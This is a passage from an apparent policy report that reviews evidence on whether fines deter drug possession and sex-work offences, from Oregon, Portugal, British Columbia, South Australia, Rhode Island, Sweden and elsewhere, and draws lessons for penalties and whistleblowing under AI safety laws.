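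The evidence on deterrence is even thinner. Only six of the 19 studies measured how many people used the drug. Of their eight results, five showed no detectable change and three showed an increase. The decriminalization studies also scored lower for quality than the legalization studies, with an average of 12.8 out of 18 compared with 14.8. Scheim and colleagues counted results without pooling them, so a study too small to detect an increase counts as much as a large one.

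One of the three increases was in American Indians' use of peyote after the United States decriminalized it for ceremonies, a change that has little to do with fines. Another was in the share of South Australian adults who had ever used cannabis. That measure includes people who tried it only once, and it can rise because people become more willing to admit use. DPMP's *Removing or reducing criminal penalties for drug use* (2024), by a team at the University of New South Wales, treats the Australian studies as good evidence that cannabis use did not increase.

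The third increase, in California, is the most interesting because little changed except the offence's label. In 2011 the state turned possession of up to an ounce from a misdemeanor into an infraction, but kept the maximum penalty at $100, where it had been since the 1970s. Past-month use then rose among students aged 17 and 18 relative to the rest of the country, but not among younger students. DPMP adds that the older students became 20% less likely than their peers elsewhere to disapprove of regular use, and 20% less likely to see it as a great health risk.

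Kahan's theory that a criminal label expresses condemnation would predict this. A simpler explanation could also be that Californians had just been through a campaign to legalize cannabis and heard many arguments in its favour. Data from one state and one age group can't show which explanation is correct.

*Cannabis decriminalization* (Grucza, Vuolo and colleagues, 2018) gives the most precise estimate. It covers five states that replaced criminal penalties with civil ones between 2008 and 2014 (Massachusetts, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maryland). Arrests of young people for drug offences fell by about 75%. The share of young people who had used cannabis in the past month changed by −0.2%, with a margin of error from −4.5% to +4.3%. If 20% had used it before the reform, that means between about 19.1% and 20.9% did afterwards. This rules out a large effect on teenagers' use, at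 least in the first few years.

Drug use could still rise slowly after the law changes. *Against the stream*, a 2019 article, cites a comparison of 38 countries in which looser cannabis laws preceded a slight rise in use among young people, detectable only after five years and mainly among girls. Three of the five states studied by Grucza and colleagues had changed their laws in 2013 or 2014, too recently to show such a delayed effect. But the 38-country comparison covers drug-law liberalization in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a fine.

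A newer review even found evidence of reduced drug use among adolescents. *Impact of illicit drug depenalisation, diversion and decriminalisation programs* (Barker, McBride and colleagues), an evidence check arranged by Australia's Sax Institute, identified 54 studies, mostly of cannabis decriminalization. The evidence on most other outcomes was limited and often contradictory. In Becker's model, a lighter penalty should not reduce use unless it is also more certain. Police who are reluctant to arrest a teenager may be willing to write a ticket, which would make a penalty more certain, but a general decline in teenage drug use could produce the same pattern.

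### Two readings of Portugal

Portugal removed criminal penalties for possessing any drug, so both sides of the debate cite it more than any other example. Favourable accounts of the reform rely heavily on a 2010 study by Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens. DPMP cites the study for its findings that drug-related deaths fell, prisons became less overcrowded, and the reform did not increase the share of people using drugs.

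Critics point out that more Portuguese adults said they had tried an illegal drug in 2007 than in 2001. Defenders reply that this figure can rise even if the law changes no one's behaviour, because older people who grew up when drugs were scarce age out of the survey and younger people enter it. DPMP argues that if use rises everywhere, a reform in one place cannot be the cause. The same reasoning underlies difference-in-differences, and it makes the defenders' reading more convincing than the critics'.

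The fall in deaths is harder to credit to the law. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, notes that decriminalization was one of 13 strategies in a national plan, which also extended services that make drug use safer and promised to double public spending on prevention and treatment over five years. Any of these could have saved lives. Portugal shows that a country that expands treatment can remove criminal penalties without a surge in drug use. Its experience is almost no evidence about fines, because the people with the heaviest drug use could not be fined.

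### The dispute over Oregon's overdose deaths

Oregon looked like a cleaner test because the promised treatment money arrived late. Measure 110 was supposed to provide about $300 million every two years, but the state had paid out only $40 million by June 2022.

Oregon had 977 unintentional overdose deaths from February to December 2021, compared with 796 in Spencer's synthetic version of the state. He concluded that decriminalization had caused 181 more deaths, an increase of 23%. When he repeated the test on the other states, none departed as far from its earlier pattern.

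Joshi and colleagues used a similar method and reported no association between the law and overdose deaths. They counted both intentional and accidental overdoses through March 2022. Their estimate was still fairly close to Spencer's, at some 11 extra deaths a month in a state of about 4.2 million people, compared with about 16. But in their study, 12 of the 49 comparison areas, none of which had made such a change, had results at least as extreme as Oregon's, so chance could easily explain the estimated increase.

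Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid so strong that a tiny dosing error can kill. It had spread through the illegal drug supply from east to west over several years. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) dated its spread in each state by the share of police drug samples that contained it. That share jumped in New England in 2014 and in Oregon in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect.

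Without an adjustment for fentanyl, the estimate from Zoorob and colleagues' model was 1.83 extra deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year. With the adjustment, the estimate was 0.51 fewer deaths, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The plausible range for 2021 and 2022 together ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more. When Zoorob and colleagues added fentanyl to Spencer's own model, his estimated effect shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. The new margin of error still included his original estimate, so this result alone doesn't refute his finding.

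The economists Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) criticize this adjustment in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, arguing that fentanyl's share of police samples depends partly on policing. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 samples, of which 20 contain fentanyl. After decriminalization, police stop seizing small amounts of other drugs, and the laboratory receives only 40 samples, still including 20 with fentanyl. The share has risen from 20% to 50% although there is no more fentanyl than before. A model that adjusts for the share would attribute to fentanyl deaths that the change in the law might have caused.

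Hall and colleagues' main estimate, from a synthetic control, is about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023. Decriminalization still appears to increase deaths when they use other measures of fentanyl. City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece that welcomes the paper, puts the increase at 38%. It adds that Hall and colleagues found no comparable rise in California, Nevada or Idaho, and that even the method of Zoorob and colleagues gives a significant increase when another year of data is included.

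Other recent findings differ. *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA* (2026) dates the change in the trend of Oregon's opioid deaths to December 2019, more than a year before Measure 110. All but one of the neighbouring states had a similar change later, but still before decriminalization. A difference-in-differences comparison with those neighbours found that decriminalization had no significant effect on opioid deaths. According to OPB (2025), a three-year project at Portland State University concluded that the pandemic and fentanyl were the main causes of the surge.

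Washington State's experience complicates every account. Its supreme court struck down the possession law in February 2021, and within months the legislature made possession a misdemeanor, a less serious crime than it had been before the ruling. Police had to offer people a referral to services at least twice before arresting them. Hall and colleagues attribute 1,895 excess deaths between 2021 and 2023 to the change, but possession was a crime in Washington for most of that time. Scientific American reports that deaths there accelerated after the new law took effect.

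If the economists are right, calling possession a crime did not protect Washington. Drug arrests fell sharply in both states, which suggests that enforcement mattered more than the wording of the statute. If they are wrong, fentanyl reached both states at about the same time and the laws had little effect. The objection to the fentanyl measure is strong enough that the 2024 study no longer settles the question. The economists' paper doesn't settle it either, because the two 2026 analyses differ so much on the neighbouring states.

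### Why deaths are a poor measure of deterrence

Even a settled answer about deaths would say little about deterrence. The number of overdose deaths depends on three things:

deaths = users × doses per user × risk of death per dose

A penalty deters by reducing the number of people who use drugs or the number of doses they take, while fentanyl increases the risk of death from each dose. Suppose 10,000 people each take 200 doses a year, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each time. About 200 of them will die. If fentanyl doubles the risk while a new penalty persuades a tenth of users to stop, deaths rise to about 360. The increase makes the penalty look harmful, even though about 400 people would have died without it.

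Drug laws can also directly affect how risky each dose is. Joshi and colleagues point out that people who fear arrest are often reluctant to call for help during an overdose, so removing criminal penalties could save lives without changing how many people use drugs. Spencer raises the opposite possibility, that arrests push some people into treatment. He could not tell which mechanism explained his result.

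Oregon's recent figures show how misleading a count of overdose deaths can be. The state had 816 overdose deaths in 2020, 1,833 in 2023 and 1,480 in 2024, according to Salem Reporter. A year after possession became a crime again, Jefferson Public Radio's *One year in, Oregon’s efforts to curb drug use* (2025) described rising arrests and an apparent fall in deaths. Deaths had started to fall while the $100 fine was still in force, so the decline is weak evidence that the arrests reduced deaths.

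Fentanyl deaths also fell nationally, by about 50% between June 2023 and August 2025, according to Midgette and Reuter (2026) in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*. They judge that neither wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, nor easier prescribing of addiction medicine was enough to explain the drop. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, consider whether a supply disruption was responsible. A decline this large across states with very different drug laws could easily hide the effect of Oregon's new penalty.

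### What drug users did

Direct evidence on drug use in Oregon is scarce. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes a survey of 468 drug users in the state in which 1.5%, or about seven people, had started after Measure 110. A large wave of new users would probably have produced a higher figure. But the survey can't show whether existing users took more drugs, and people who had recently started may have been harder to find. No study appears to have measured drug use in Oregon since possession became a crime again, although that change would be the closest parallel to adding prison terms to a law that has only fines.

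Ali, Mende-Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Stable patterns, shifting risks*, interviewed 75 people in British Columbia who used illegal drugs at least three times a week. Most reported little or no change in their use, either after the province decriminalized possession or after it banned possession in public. They attributed their use to dependence, routine and circumstances such as housing. Many had felt less shame and fear under decriminalization, and lost much of that relief after the public ban.

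The law did affect how people behaved around their drug use. In earlier interviews by the same team, a few people said they had begun carrying less than 2.5 grams to stay under the limit. After the 2024 ban, people moved out of public view, often to places where nobody could help if they overdosed. They responded to the penalty by changing what was fairly easy to change, but kept using drugs. An AI developer might similarly file its reports on time to avoid a fine but release its models on the same schedule as before.

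In *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses*, Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2025) found that opioid hospitalizations in British Columbia rose by 1.27 per 100,000 people per quarter after decriminalization, or about 70 patients in a population of 5.6 million. They found no clear change in deaths. The province was already letting doctors prescribe opioids as a safer alternative to street drugs, and some of those pills reached the illegal market, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. The increase in hospitalizations was also no longer statistically significant when Nguyen and colleagues left out two of the six comparison provinces. More hospital visits could mean more drug use, or the same amount of use by people less afraid to seek help.

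### Do fines deter as well as prison, or does neither deter?

If drug use stays the same when a fine replaces a criminal penalty, the fine may deter people as well as the threat of jail did, or neither may have deterred many people. Only the first explanation would reassure a legislature that relies on fines to enforce AI safety rules.

The low chance of punishment favours the second. At the estimated Australian rate of one prosecution for every 30,000 drug offences, someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a conviction faces an expected cost of 33 cents per offence. At the same odds, a $100 fine has an expected cost of a third of a cent. Hardly anyone would give up a drug over either amount, so Becker's model predicts almost no change in use when a fine replaces a conviction. This would hold even for people who care a great deal about penalties they expect to receive.

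The result would be the same if people didn't know the law had changed, and in one survey of Oregon drug users, only 13% knew that the state had decriminalized all drugs.

Evidence from British Columbia could in principle separate the two explanations, because the government there removed every penalty instead of keeping a fine. If fines deter, use should rise more there than in places that keep one. The people interviewed in British Columbia reported no such rise, which again suggests that penalties matter little. But they were all frequent users, many of them dependent, and so among the least able to respond to a penalty. The interviews didn't include people who might try a drug for the first time, who are easier to deter.

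The teenagers in the five eastern states were more typical of potential users, and arrests there fell by three-quarters with no visible effect on cannabis use. Tickets may have deterred some of them as effectively as arrests had, but it seems more likely that most never thought about the police, because people are so rarely caught with a small amount of cannabis. The main evidence against this view is the economists' estimate for Oregon and Washington. If deaths rose there because more people used drugs, then arrests had been deterring some users, and a $100 fine that nobody had to pay was less effective.

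Switching to a fine probably changes cannabis use by a few per cent at most. For harder drugs, the effect is uncertain and depends on how much enforcement falls at the same time. Neither result supports the claim that fines alone will deter AI developers. A state can list the companies covered by its AI law, require audits of them and read what they publish, so their chance of punishment could be thousands of times higher than a drug user's. When punishment is that likely, its size and type start to matter, and drug possession offers almost no evidence about their effects under those conditions.

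## Sex-work laws that fine the seller, the buyer or neither

A sale of sex involves two people, and a government can penalize the seller, the buyer, both or neither. Sex-work laws therefore offer evidence about which party to penalize. Drug laws seldom involve that choice, because someone who possesses drugs breaks the law alone.

| Place and year | Who is penalized | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (as of 2015) | Seller | Administrative fine of 1,500 to 2,000 rubles |
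| France, 2016 | Buyer | Fine of up to €1,500, or €3,750 for a repeat offence |
| Sweden, 1999 | Buyer | A crime, for most of the law's history usually punished by a fine, though prison was possible |
| Northern Ireland, 2015 | Buyer | A crime, punishable by a fine or prison |
| New Zealand, 2003 | Neither | None |

Russia's fine is the closest of these to the Czech fine for drug possession. The Moscow Times' *Amnesty International Highlights Russia's Prostitution Problem* reports a fine of $21 to $29 and more than 9,000 fines in 2014. The leader of Silver Rose, an association of Russian sex workers, said the country had three million sex workers. If she was right, courts fined about one in 330 that year, and the fines averaged 6 rubles per sex worker in the country. If the true number was a tenth of hers, the average was still only 60 rubles. Ukraine removed criminal liability for selling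 sex in 2006 but likewise kept an administrative offence with a small fine.

France and Sweden both penalize buyers, and comparing them could help to separate the effect of a criminal label from the effect of a severe punishment. Sweden makes buying sex a crime but has sent few buyers to prison for it. France punishes a first purchase with a fine and no prison. If Kahan was right that a criminal label deters by expressing condemnation, Swedes should be more reluctant to buy sex than French people who face a similar fine and a similar chance of getting caught. No study appears to have made that comparison, and it would be an imperfect test because French law treats a first purchase as a *contravention*, the lowest grade of criminal offence, rather than a civil matter.

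New Zealand removed its penalties for adults who buy or sell sex. *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers' health* (Platt, Grenfell and colleagues, 2018) calls this "full decriminalisation", as most researchers do. Under the definitions this report uses for drugs, it is legalization, because the trade is lawful and subject to workplace safety rules. The law still requires condoms and bars migrants without permanent residency from selling sex.

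In studies of sex work, "decriminalization" usually means removing every penalty, not replacing a conviction with a fine.

### Whether penalties shrink the market

Basic economics predicts that the amount of sex sold will not depend on which party faces the penalty. Suppose a sale is priced at $100 and the law adds an expected fine of $10. A buyer who faces the fine will offer less, and a seller who faces it will charge more. Either way, they share the cost in the same proportions and the number of sales falls by the same amount. The prediction fails if one party is easier to catch or more afraid of exposure, as a married buyer might be.

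The best evidence that penalties had deterred anyone comes from Rhode Island, which legalized indoor prostitution by accident. In 1980 its legislature rewrote the statute to speed up cases against street prostitution and deleted the ban on prostitution itself. Police kept arresting massage parlour workers until 2003, when a judge ruled that indoor prostitution was not a crime. The state made it a crime again in 2009.

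Cunningham and Shah (2018), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, studied the years in between. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that prostitution arrests fell from 381 to 275 a year when the ruling came. The average number of massage-parlour advertisements in a Providence weekly rose from about 6 to 12.5, while restaurant advertisements in the same weekly rose only from 17.3 to 18.7. Prices fell by about 15%, which suggests that more sellers had entered the market. Advertisements are an imperfect measure, because a business that no longer fears the police has more reason to advertise, but it is hard to explain the fall in prices that way.

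This looks quite different from cannabis, where use barely changed when penalties fell. One likely reason is that a massage parlour has an address, a telephone number and an owner who must decide whether to invest. Police can find it much more easily than they can find a cannabis user, so its owner has more reason to think about the law. In this respect, an AI developer is more like a massage parlour owner than a cannabis user.

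The district of Malang, in East Java, Indonesia, moved in the opposite direction, from tolerance to penalties. In July 2014 it announced that it would close its recognized brothel areas that November. *Crimes Against Morality* (Cameron, Seager and Shah, 2020) compares sex workers in Malang and two neighbouring districts before and after the closure, using an earlier survey done for a planned study of savings accounts. The number of sex workers fell by about half at the closed sites and held steady elsewhere.

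Five years later the total number of sex workers across the three districts had returned to its original level, although police were still raiding the closed sites. The share working along railway lines, in markets and in other informal places had risen from 10% to 29%. Cameron and colleagues accept that the total might have grown further without the closures, so the policy may have had some lasting effect. It was harsher than a fine because officials closed workplaces, but looser because they relied on raids and penalties rather than prosecutions.

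The evidence on Sweden's ban on buying sex is disputed. An official inquiry concluded in 2010 that street prostitution had halved since the ban, and that Norway and Denmark had about three times as many people selling sex on the street as Sweden. Supporters of the ban rely heavily on the reported halving, and the comparison with neighbouring countries gives it some support. Critics answer that the government had told the inquiry to assume the ban would stay, and that sellers were moving indoors and online anyway. Cameron and colleagues cite other, mostly qualitative studies that describe an immediate fall in street prostitution followed by a return.

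Northern Ireland made buying sex a crime in 2015 and had to review the law after three years. Ellison, Ni Dhonaill and Early carried out that review, *A review of the criminalisation of the payment for sexual services* (2019), for the Department of Justice, which describes the effect on demand as minimal. According to National Ugly Mugs, an organization that records crimes against sex workers, only 11% of clients said they intended to stop buying. *Sex-Work Law Review Shows Minimal Effect On Demand* (4NI, 2019) adds that reported demand rose between June 2015 and December 2018, that street prostitution declined, and that police made 15 arrests.

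Fein and Fisher (2019), writing for a group that campaigns for penalties on buyers, deny in *Response to the Queen's University Belfast review* that these findings show the law has failed. They have a point about demand, because the review compared Northern Ireland with its own past, and demand might have risen even more without the ban. But it matters more that police made only 15 arrests. A buyer who reads the news would have concluded that the police were not looking for him, so the review mostly shows that making buying a crime, with hardly any enforcement, did not noticeably reduce demand.

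### Working off a fine

Becker's prediction that a fine reduces offences can fail for someone who needs a fixed income and has only one way to earn it. For example, a seller who needs 30,000 rubles a month for rent and food and earns 2,000 from each client has to see 15 clients. If police fine her 2,000 rubles twice in a month, she needs 34,000 and has to see 17. The fines deter her only if they lead her to leave the trade, and for that she needs another job.

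Fines can also make it harder to leave sex work. According to SWAN, a sex workers' rights network, police in Russia keep a permanent record of the fine, and some people have lost the chance of another job because an employer learned of it.

Penalizing buyers doesn't entirely protect sellers from this problem. In the $100 example, the seller bears part of the buyer's expected fine through a lower price and loses the clients who stay away. Platt and colleagues cite interviews from Sweden and Canada in which sellers said they worked longer hours after police began targeting buyers, because they had fewer clients. The model predicts this response from people with fixed expenses.

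No study seems to have measured how many extra sales a fine causes. Platt and colleagues found many accounts of fines and extortion cutting into sellers' income, but the evidence that sellers then sell more to make up the loss comes mostly from interviews. In East Java, Cameron and colleagues found no significant change in the number of clients or hours per worker after the closures. The effect is plausible for poor sellers whom police fine often, but it would be too small to detect at a rate of one fine a year for every 330 people.

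A large AI developer does not need to break the rule again to cover its bills after a fine, but a fine might push a start-up that is running out of cash to release its next model before finishing the tests. This is one reason to scale fines to a company's revenue, as the EU does for its larger developers.

### Safety, measured several ways

A law can shrink the market while making each sale more dangerous, as happened in East Java. Tests showed that the rate of sexually transmitted infections among sex workers at the closed sites rose by 27 percentage points compared with those elsewhere, or 58% above the starting level. The main cause was probably a shortage of condoms. Health workers had stopped supplying free ones, the price more than tripled, and women became 52 percentage points less likely to be able to show an interviewer a condom. The study covered only 17 worksites, and Cameron and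 colleagues did not test women who had left sex work. But the increase was about as large when they followed the same women over time.

In Rhode Island the sex market grew, while Cunningham and Shah estimate that reported rapes fell by 30% and gonorrhoea among women by more than 40%. These estimates cover the whole population, not only sex workers. They used a synthetic control, and when they ran the same test on 41 other states, only Arkansas showed a larger break from its earlier pattern of rapes.

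Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019) reject these results in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, partly because they argue that indoor prostitution became lawful in 1980 and a study that dates the change to 2003 ignores 23 years. They are right about the law, and Cunningham and Shah describe the 1980 amendment themselves. But police were still making arrests in massage parlours in 2003, and people respond more to the risk of arrest than to a clause that almost nobody had noticed.

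Their other objection, that the size of the fall depends on the starting year, is more damaging. Rhode Island recorded 36.9 rapes per 100,000 people in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The 2004 rate was 40% below the 2003 rate but only about 22% below the average for 2001 and 2002, a fall that is still large but easier to attribute to chance in a small state. Cunningham and Shah did not rely on 2003 alone, since they matched the state's record back to 1960. They also admit that their explanation is speculative. They think some violent men bought sex instead of committing rape, but their evidence is a survey correlation and an anecdote.

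Nine Dutch cities opened zones where street prostitution was legal. *Street Prostitution Zones and Crime* (Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw, 2017) compared 25 Dutch cities between 1994 and 2011 and found that recorded sexual abuse and rape fell by 30% to 40% in the first two years after a zone opened. The effect lasted where the city also licensed the sellers, and drug crime fell there too. But a Cato Institute summary of the same research, also titled *Street Prostitution Zones and Crime*, reports that the share of people who perceived a drug nuisance rose by about six percentage points, and that the burden fell on those who lived near a zone.

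Both studies suggest that lawful places to sell sex can reduce sexual violence, but neither tests a ban on buying it. Cameron and colleagues mention a 2019 working paper by Riccardo Ciacci which found that Sweden's ban increased rape. The three results are consistent, but all depend on crimes the police knew about.

Platt and colleagues reviewed research on sex workers. Sellers who had experienced repressive policing, such as arrests, raids or extortion, had about three times the odds of violence from clients and others. If 20% of sellers without that experience had suffered violence, the figure for those with it would be about 43%. The association is strong, but it is weak evidence that repressive policing causes violence, because someone who works on a dark street is likely to meet both more police and more violent clients. It also concerns police conduct rather than the content of the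 law. None of the review's 40 quantitative studies isolated the effect of penalizing buyers or of removing all penalties.

The closest thing to a test of penalizing buyers instead of sellers took place in Vancouver, where police decided in 2013 to pursue clients and third parties and leave sellers alone. Violence against sellers did not clearly change, but the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of violence could have fallen by 40% or doubled. Sellers more often reported having to rush negotiations with clients because police were near, which left them less time to judge whether a man was dangerous.

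Northern Ireland's Department of Justice reports that the review could not attribute any increase in crime against sex workers to the law. It did find that sex workers were more afraid of crime and felt more marginalized. Opponents of the ban often cite this fear as evidence that crime rose, while supporters sometimes treat the lack of proof as a sign that sex workers are safe.

Newer research has not settled the matter. McCann, Crawford and Hallett (2021), in *Sex Worker Health Outcomes in High-Income Countries of Varied Regulatory Environments*, reviewed 95 articles and found that sex workers had better health where sex work was legal or decriminalized. Püffel, Orbay and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of sexual violence against sex workers*, reviewed 207 studies with almost 158,000 participants but had too little data to say whether the legal model changes the risk of sexual violence.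 Almost half of the studies came from places that ban both buying and selling, 15 came from places that ban only buying, and one came from a place with full decriminalization.

### Who goes to the police

Recorded crime depends on both the amount of violence and the share that victims report. Cunningham and Shah cite a study in which only 34% of sex workers who had suffered violence from clients told the police. If 100 sellers are assaulted and 34 report it, the police record 34 crimes. If a new law cuts the assaults to 70 but half of the victims report them, the police record 35, and the law appears to have achieved nothing. In Rhode Island and the Netherlands, recorded rape fell even though sellers probably had less to fear from the police, so better reporting can't explain the improvement.

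A fine on the seller directly discourages reporting to the police. Sex workers' reasons for not reporting, according to Platt and colleagues, included fear of arrest, fear that officers would blame them, and unpaid fines. The last reason exists only where sex workers are fined. A woman who owes a fine risks having to pay it when she walks into a police station, so a penalty meant to be mild keeps her away from the police for as long as she owes the money.

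In Russia, a seller who reports an attack in a shared flat may also expose whoever rents it to a serious charge. *Sex Workers, Unite! (Litigating for Sex Workers' Freedom of Association in Russia)* (2014) notes that people who organize prostitution there face up to eight years in prison. Silver Rose told a United Nations committee that fines and raids made its members more vulnerable to violence, though it drew on its own casework and was arguing for repeal.

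A seller who faces no fine can still lose her income, her home or her right to stay in the country. Some sellers in Sweden do not feel free to go to the police, even though the law exempts them from punishment. In interviews from Sweden and Canada, sellers feared that officers would use a report to find their clients or to watch the place where they worked. Laws against brothel-keeping can also apply to two women who share a flat for safety, and Sweden has deported migrants who sold sex.

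Reporting seems to have improved most in New Zealand. Sex workers there said they were more confident reporting violent clients and exploitative managers, and courts dealt with some police officers who had abused their power. Some officers still treated a client's refusal to pay as a breach of contract rather than a crime. This evidence comes from interviews in four papers covered by Platt and colleagues' review, and nobody has measured whether a larger share of assaults is now reported to the police.

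### Whom to penalize in an AI company

The lesson for AI laws is that punishing people who took part in a violation gives them a reason to keep quiet, and the person who knows most about it is often one of them. At an AI developer, that person may be the engineer who saw a bad test result and left it out of a report. SB 53 fines the company, so the engineer can go to the attorney general without confessing to an offence under that law. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty for defying an emergency order might apply to the staff who kept the model running. A legislature that wanted them to come forward could promise not to prosecute those who report early, or reserve prison for the people who gave the instructions.

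The Swedish interviews suggest that exempting people with information from the fine may still not be enough to get them to report. Engineers hold shares in the developer, and the developer pays the auditors that Illinois will require. Neither would owe the fine, but both could lose money if it were large. Hugging Face had no such reason to stay silent, and it disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did. Victims and rivals will often be better sources than insiders if the violation leaves a trace outside the company. Whether the company would report itself depends on what it would gain by doing so.

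Sex work and AI development endanger different people, which limits the comparison. Most of these studies examine whether a law makes sex workers safer, and many of the laws penalize sex workers themselves. Fining a seller for an act that mainly endangers her can defeat the purpose of the law. An AI safety rule protects outsiders from the developer, so evidence that penalties harm sellers is not a reason to exempt developers from penalties. Late incident reporting also involves no buyer whom the state could penalize instead, so a state that wants to deter it has to penalize the company or someone in it.

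## How fines for drug possession were enforced

Whether a small fine is a real threat depends on whether officials impose it and collect the money. South Australia and Oregon both replaced criminal penalties for possession with small fines. South Australian police issued so many fines that courts may have convicted more people than they would have under the old law, whereas Oregon collected less than a tenth of the money its courts imposed in fines.

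### More fines and more convictions in South Australia

Since April 1987, police in South Australia have been able to give an adult with a small amount of cannabis a "cannabis expiation notice". Anyone who pays the fee on time avoids court and a conviction. *The Social Impacts of the Cannabis Expiation Notice Scheme in South Australia* (Ali, Christie et al., 1999) reported that the number of notices almost tripled within six years. The table adds later figures from *Offences Under the Cannabis Expiation Notice Scheme in South Australia* (Christie and Ali, 2000) and from South Australia Police.

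| Financial year | Notices issued |
|---|---|
| 1987/88 | 6,231 |
| 1993/94 | 17,425 |
| 1995/96 | 16,321 |
| 1996/97 | More than 18,000 |
| 2013/14 | 9,204 |
| 2020/21 | 4,920 |

Criminologists call this "net widening", meaning that a milder penalty reaches more people than the harsher one did. Cannabis use changed far too little in those years to explain the increase.

These figures start with the scheme, so they don't show how many people police caught under the old law. For a cost estimate, Ali and colleagues assumed that without the scheme police would have detected about 7,500 offences in 1995/96, fewer than half the number of notices they issued that year. The growth after 1987 is well documented, but the comparison with the old law depends on that assumption.

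The main cause was probably that a notice takes much less work than a prosecution. An officer could write one on the spot, without going to court or storing the drugs as evidence. Ali and colleagues estimated that the whole scheme cost A$1.24 million in 1995/96, or about A$76 per notice, including the cost of taking non-payers to court. Prosecuting 7,500 people would have cost A$2.01 million, or about A$268 each. Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the offence. The scheme also brought in A$1.68 million, so the state made money on it.

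Police also became stricter with people they came across by chance. Single, Christie and Ali (2000), in *The impact of cannabis decriminalisation in Australia and the United States*, report that officers had often let minor offenders off with an informal warning, but began to record every offence formally once they could issue a notice. Consistent with this, only 8% of interviewed offenders who had paid a South Australian notice said police had come with a search warrant, compared with 36% of those convicted in Western Australia, which still prosecuted minor cannabis offences.

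Even so, Western Australia shows that police can enforce a criminal law widely if they choose to. In 1993, police there recorded about 710 offences of possessing cannabis or smoking equipment per 100,000 people. South Australia's rate in 1991/92 was about 900, but that included growing a few plants, which accounted for a fifth of its notices. The fine's main advantage may have been that it made wide enforcement cheap.

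### How an unpaid fine became a conviction

Fewer than half of the South Australians who received a notice paid it. The share who paid fell from about 55% in the first years to about 45% in the early 1990s. Police sent most unpaid notices for prosecution, and about nine in ten of those cases ended in a conviction. In the five years to mid-1996, courts recorded 37,470 convictions for unpaid notices, equal to 46% of all notices issued.

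That is about 7,500 convictions a year, the same as the number of offences police would supposedly have found without the scheme. Christie and Ali concluded that the scheme may have increased convictions. The government had introduced notices partly to spare minor offenders a criminal record.

Most of the non-payers researchers interviewed said they couldn't afford the fee. The average notice was for only A$70, but going to court added about A$100, so people who were short of money ended up owing more. Three-quarters of the non-payers didn't know that failing to pay would give them a criminal record. Most of those who paid said they wanted to avoid court and a record. The sample was small and included many heavy users, but it suggests that the threat of a conviction made people pay, provided they knew about it.

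In 1997 the state began to let people pay in instalments or do community service instead, and it put clearer warnings on the notices. Christie and Ali found that the new payment options raised the share of people who paid only slightly. The state also made convictions automatic. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *Expiation of simple cannabis offences* describes the process:

1. The person has 28 days to pay the fee.
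2. If they don't, they receive a reminder with an extra charge.
3. If they still don't pay, the registrar of the Magistrates Court makes an enforcement order.
4. The law then treats the person as convicted and fines them the unpaid amount.

A judge considers the evidence only if the person chooses to be prosecuted instead of paying. The Northern Territory has a similar fine but treats unpaid fines as a debt to the state, although non-payers may also be prosecuted.

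Net widening did not last. Police figures show that the number of notices fell by almost half between 2013/14 and 2020/21, although the Scottish Government reports that it has continued to rise. Part of the fall since the 1990s may be due to a new form that can list several offences, and the pandemic probably affected the last two years of data. Still, the number of notices issued under the same law can vary from 18,000 in one year to 5,000 in another, depending on what police choose to do.

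A milder penalty does not always lead to wider enforcement. In the American states that reduced their cannabis penalties in the 1970s, Single and colleagues found that police generally moved resources to trafficking and other drugs.

### Oregon's unpaid tickets

Under Measure 110, police in Oregon could write a ticket for possession, and a court would cancel the fine if the person completed a health screening by telephone. The Oregon Judicial Department's *Measure 110* counts 10,028 cases between February 2021 and August 2024. Courts convicted people of the violation in 8,842 of them, including 7,925 in which the person had failed to appear. Courts dismissed another 704, but only 85 of those files contained proof of a screening.

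Oregon collected about 9% of the fines that courts imposed for drug possession, or less than $8 per ticket. By the last week of decriminalization, courts had imposed $899,413 and the state had collected $78,143, according to the Rogue Valley Times' *Oregon's drug decriminalization experiment ends this weekend*.

The telephone screening did no better. The Associated Press (2022) reported that police wrote roughly 2,000 tickets in the first year, but only 92 of the people ticketed called the hotline and only 19 asked for help finding services. A Portland police sergeant told OPB (2024) that his bicycle squad had written more than 700 tickets in a year and he knew of two people who had called. In July 2024 the state was still paying $130,000 a month for the service, or about $10,700 for each call from someone with a ticket, according to The Astorian's *Oregon still pays for little used Measure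 110 hotline* (2024).

People had little reason to pay the fine or call the treatment hotline. In 2021 Oregon's legislature barred courts from punishing anyone for failing to appear over one of these tickets. In Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, courts eventually sent unpaid fines to debt collectors, and Willamette Week's *Few Drug Offenders Bother Calling a Treatment Hotline* (2023) found that only ten people there had paid by May 2023. South Australia collected a much larger share of its fines, probably because people who didn't pay could be convicted. But the people ticketed in the two places also differed. More than half of Oregon's tickets were for methamphetamine, and many of the people who received them may have been in no condition to deal with a court.

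Many officers stopped writing tickets or never started. Willamette Week reports that a 2023 state audit found "variability" between areas in how willing officers were to write them and to encourage people to call the hotline. According to court figures, Josephine County, with fewer than 90,000 residents, had 1,609 cases, while Washington County, with about 600,000, had 102. A Josephine County resident was about 100 times as likely to get a ticket, a gap much too large for differences in drug use to explain.

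### After possession became a crime again

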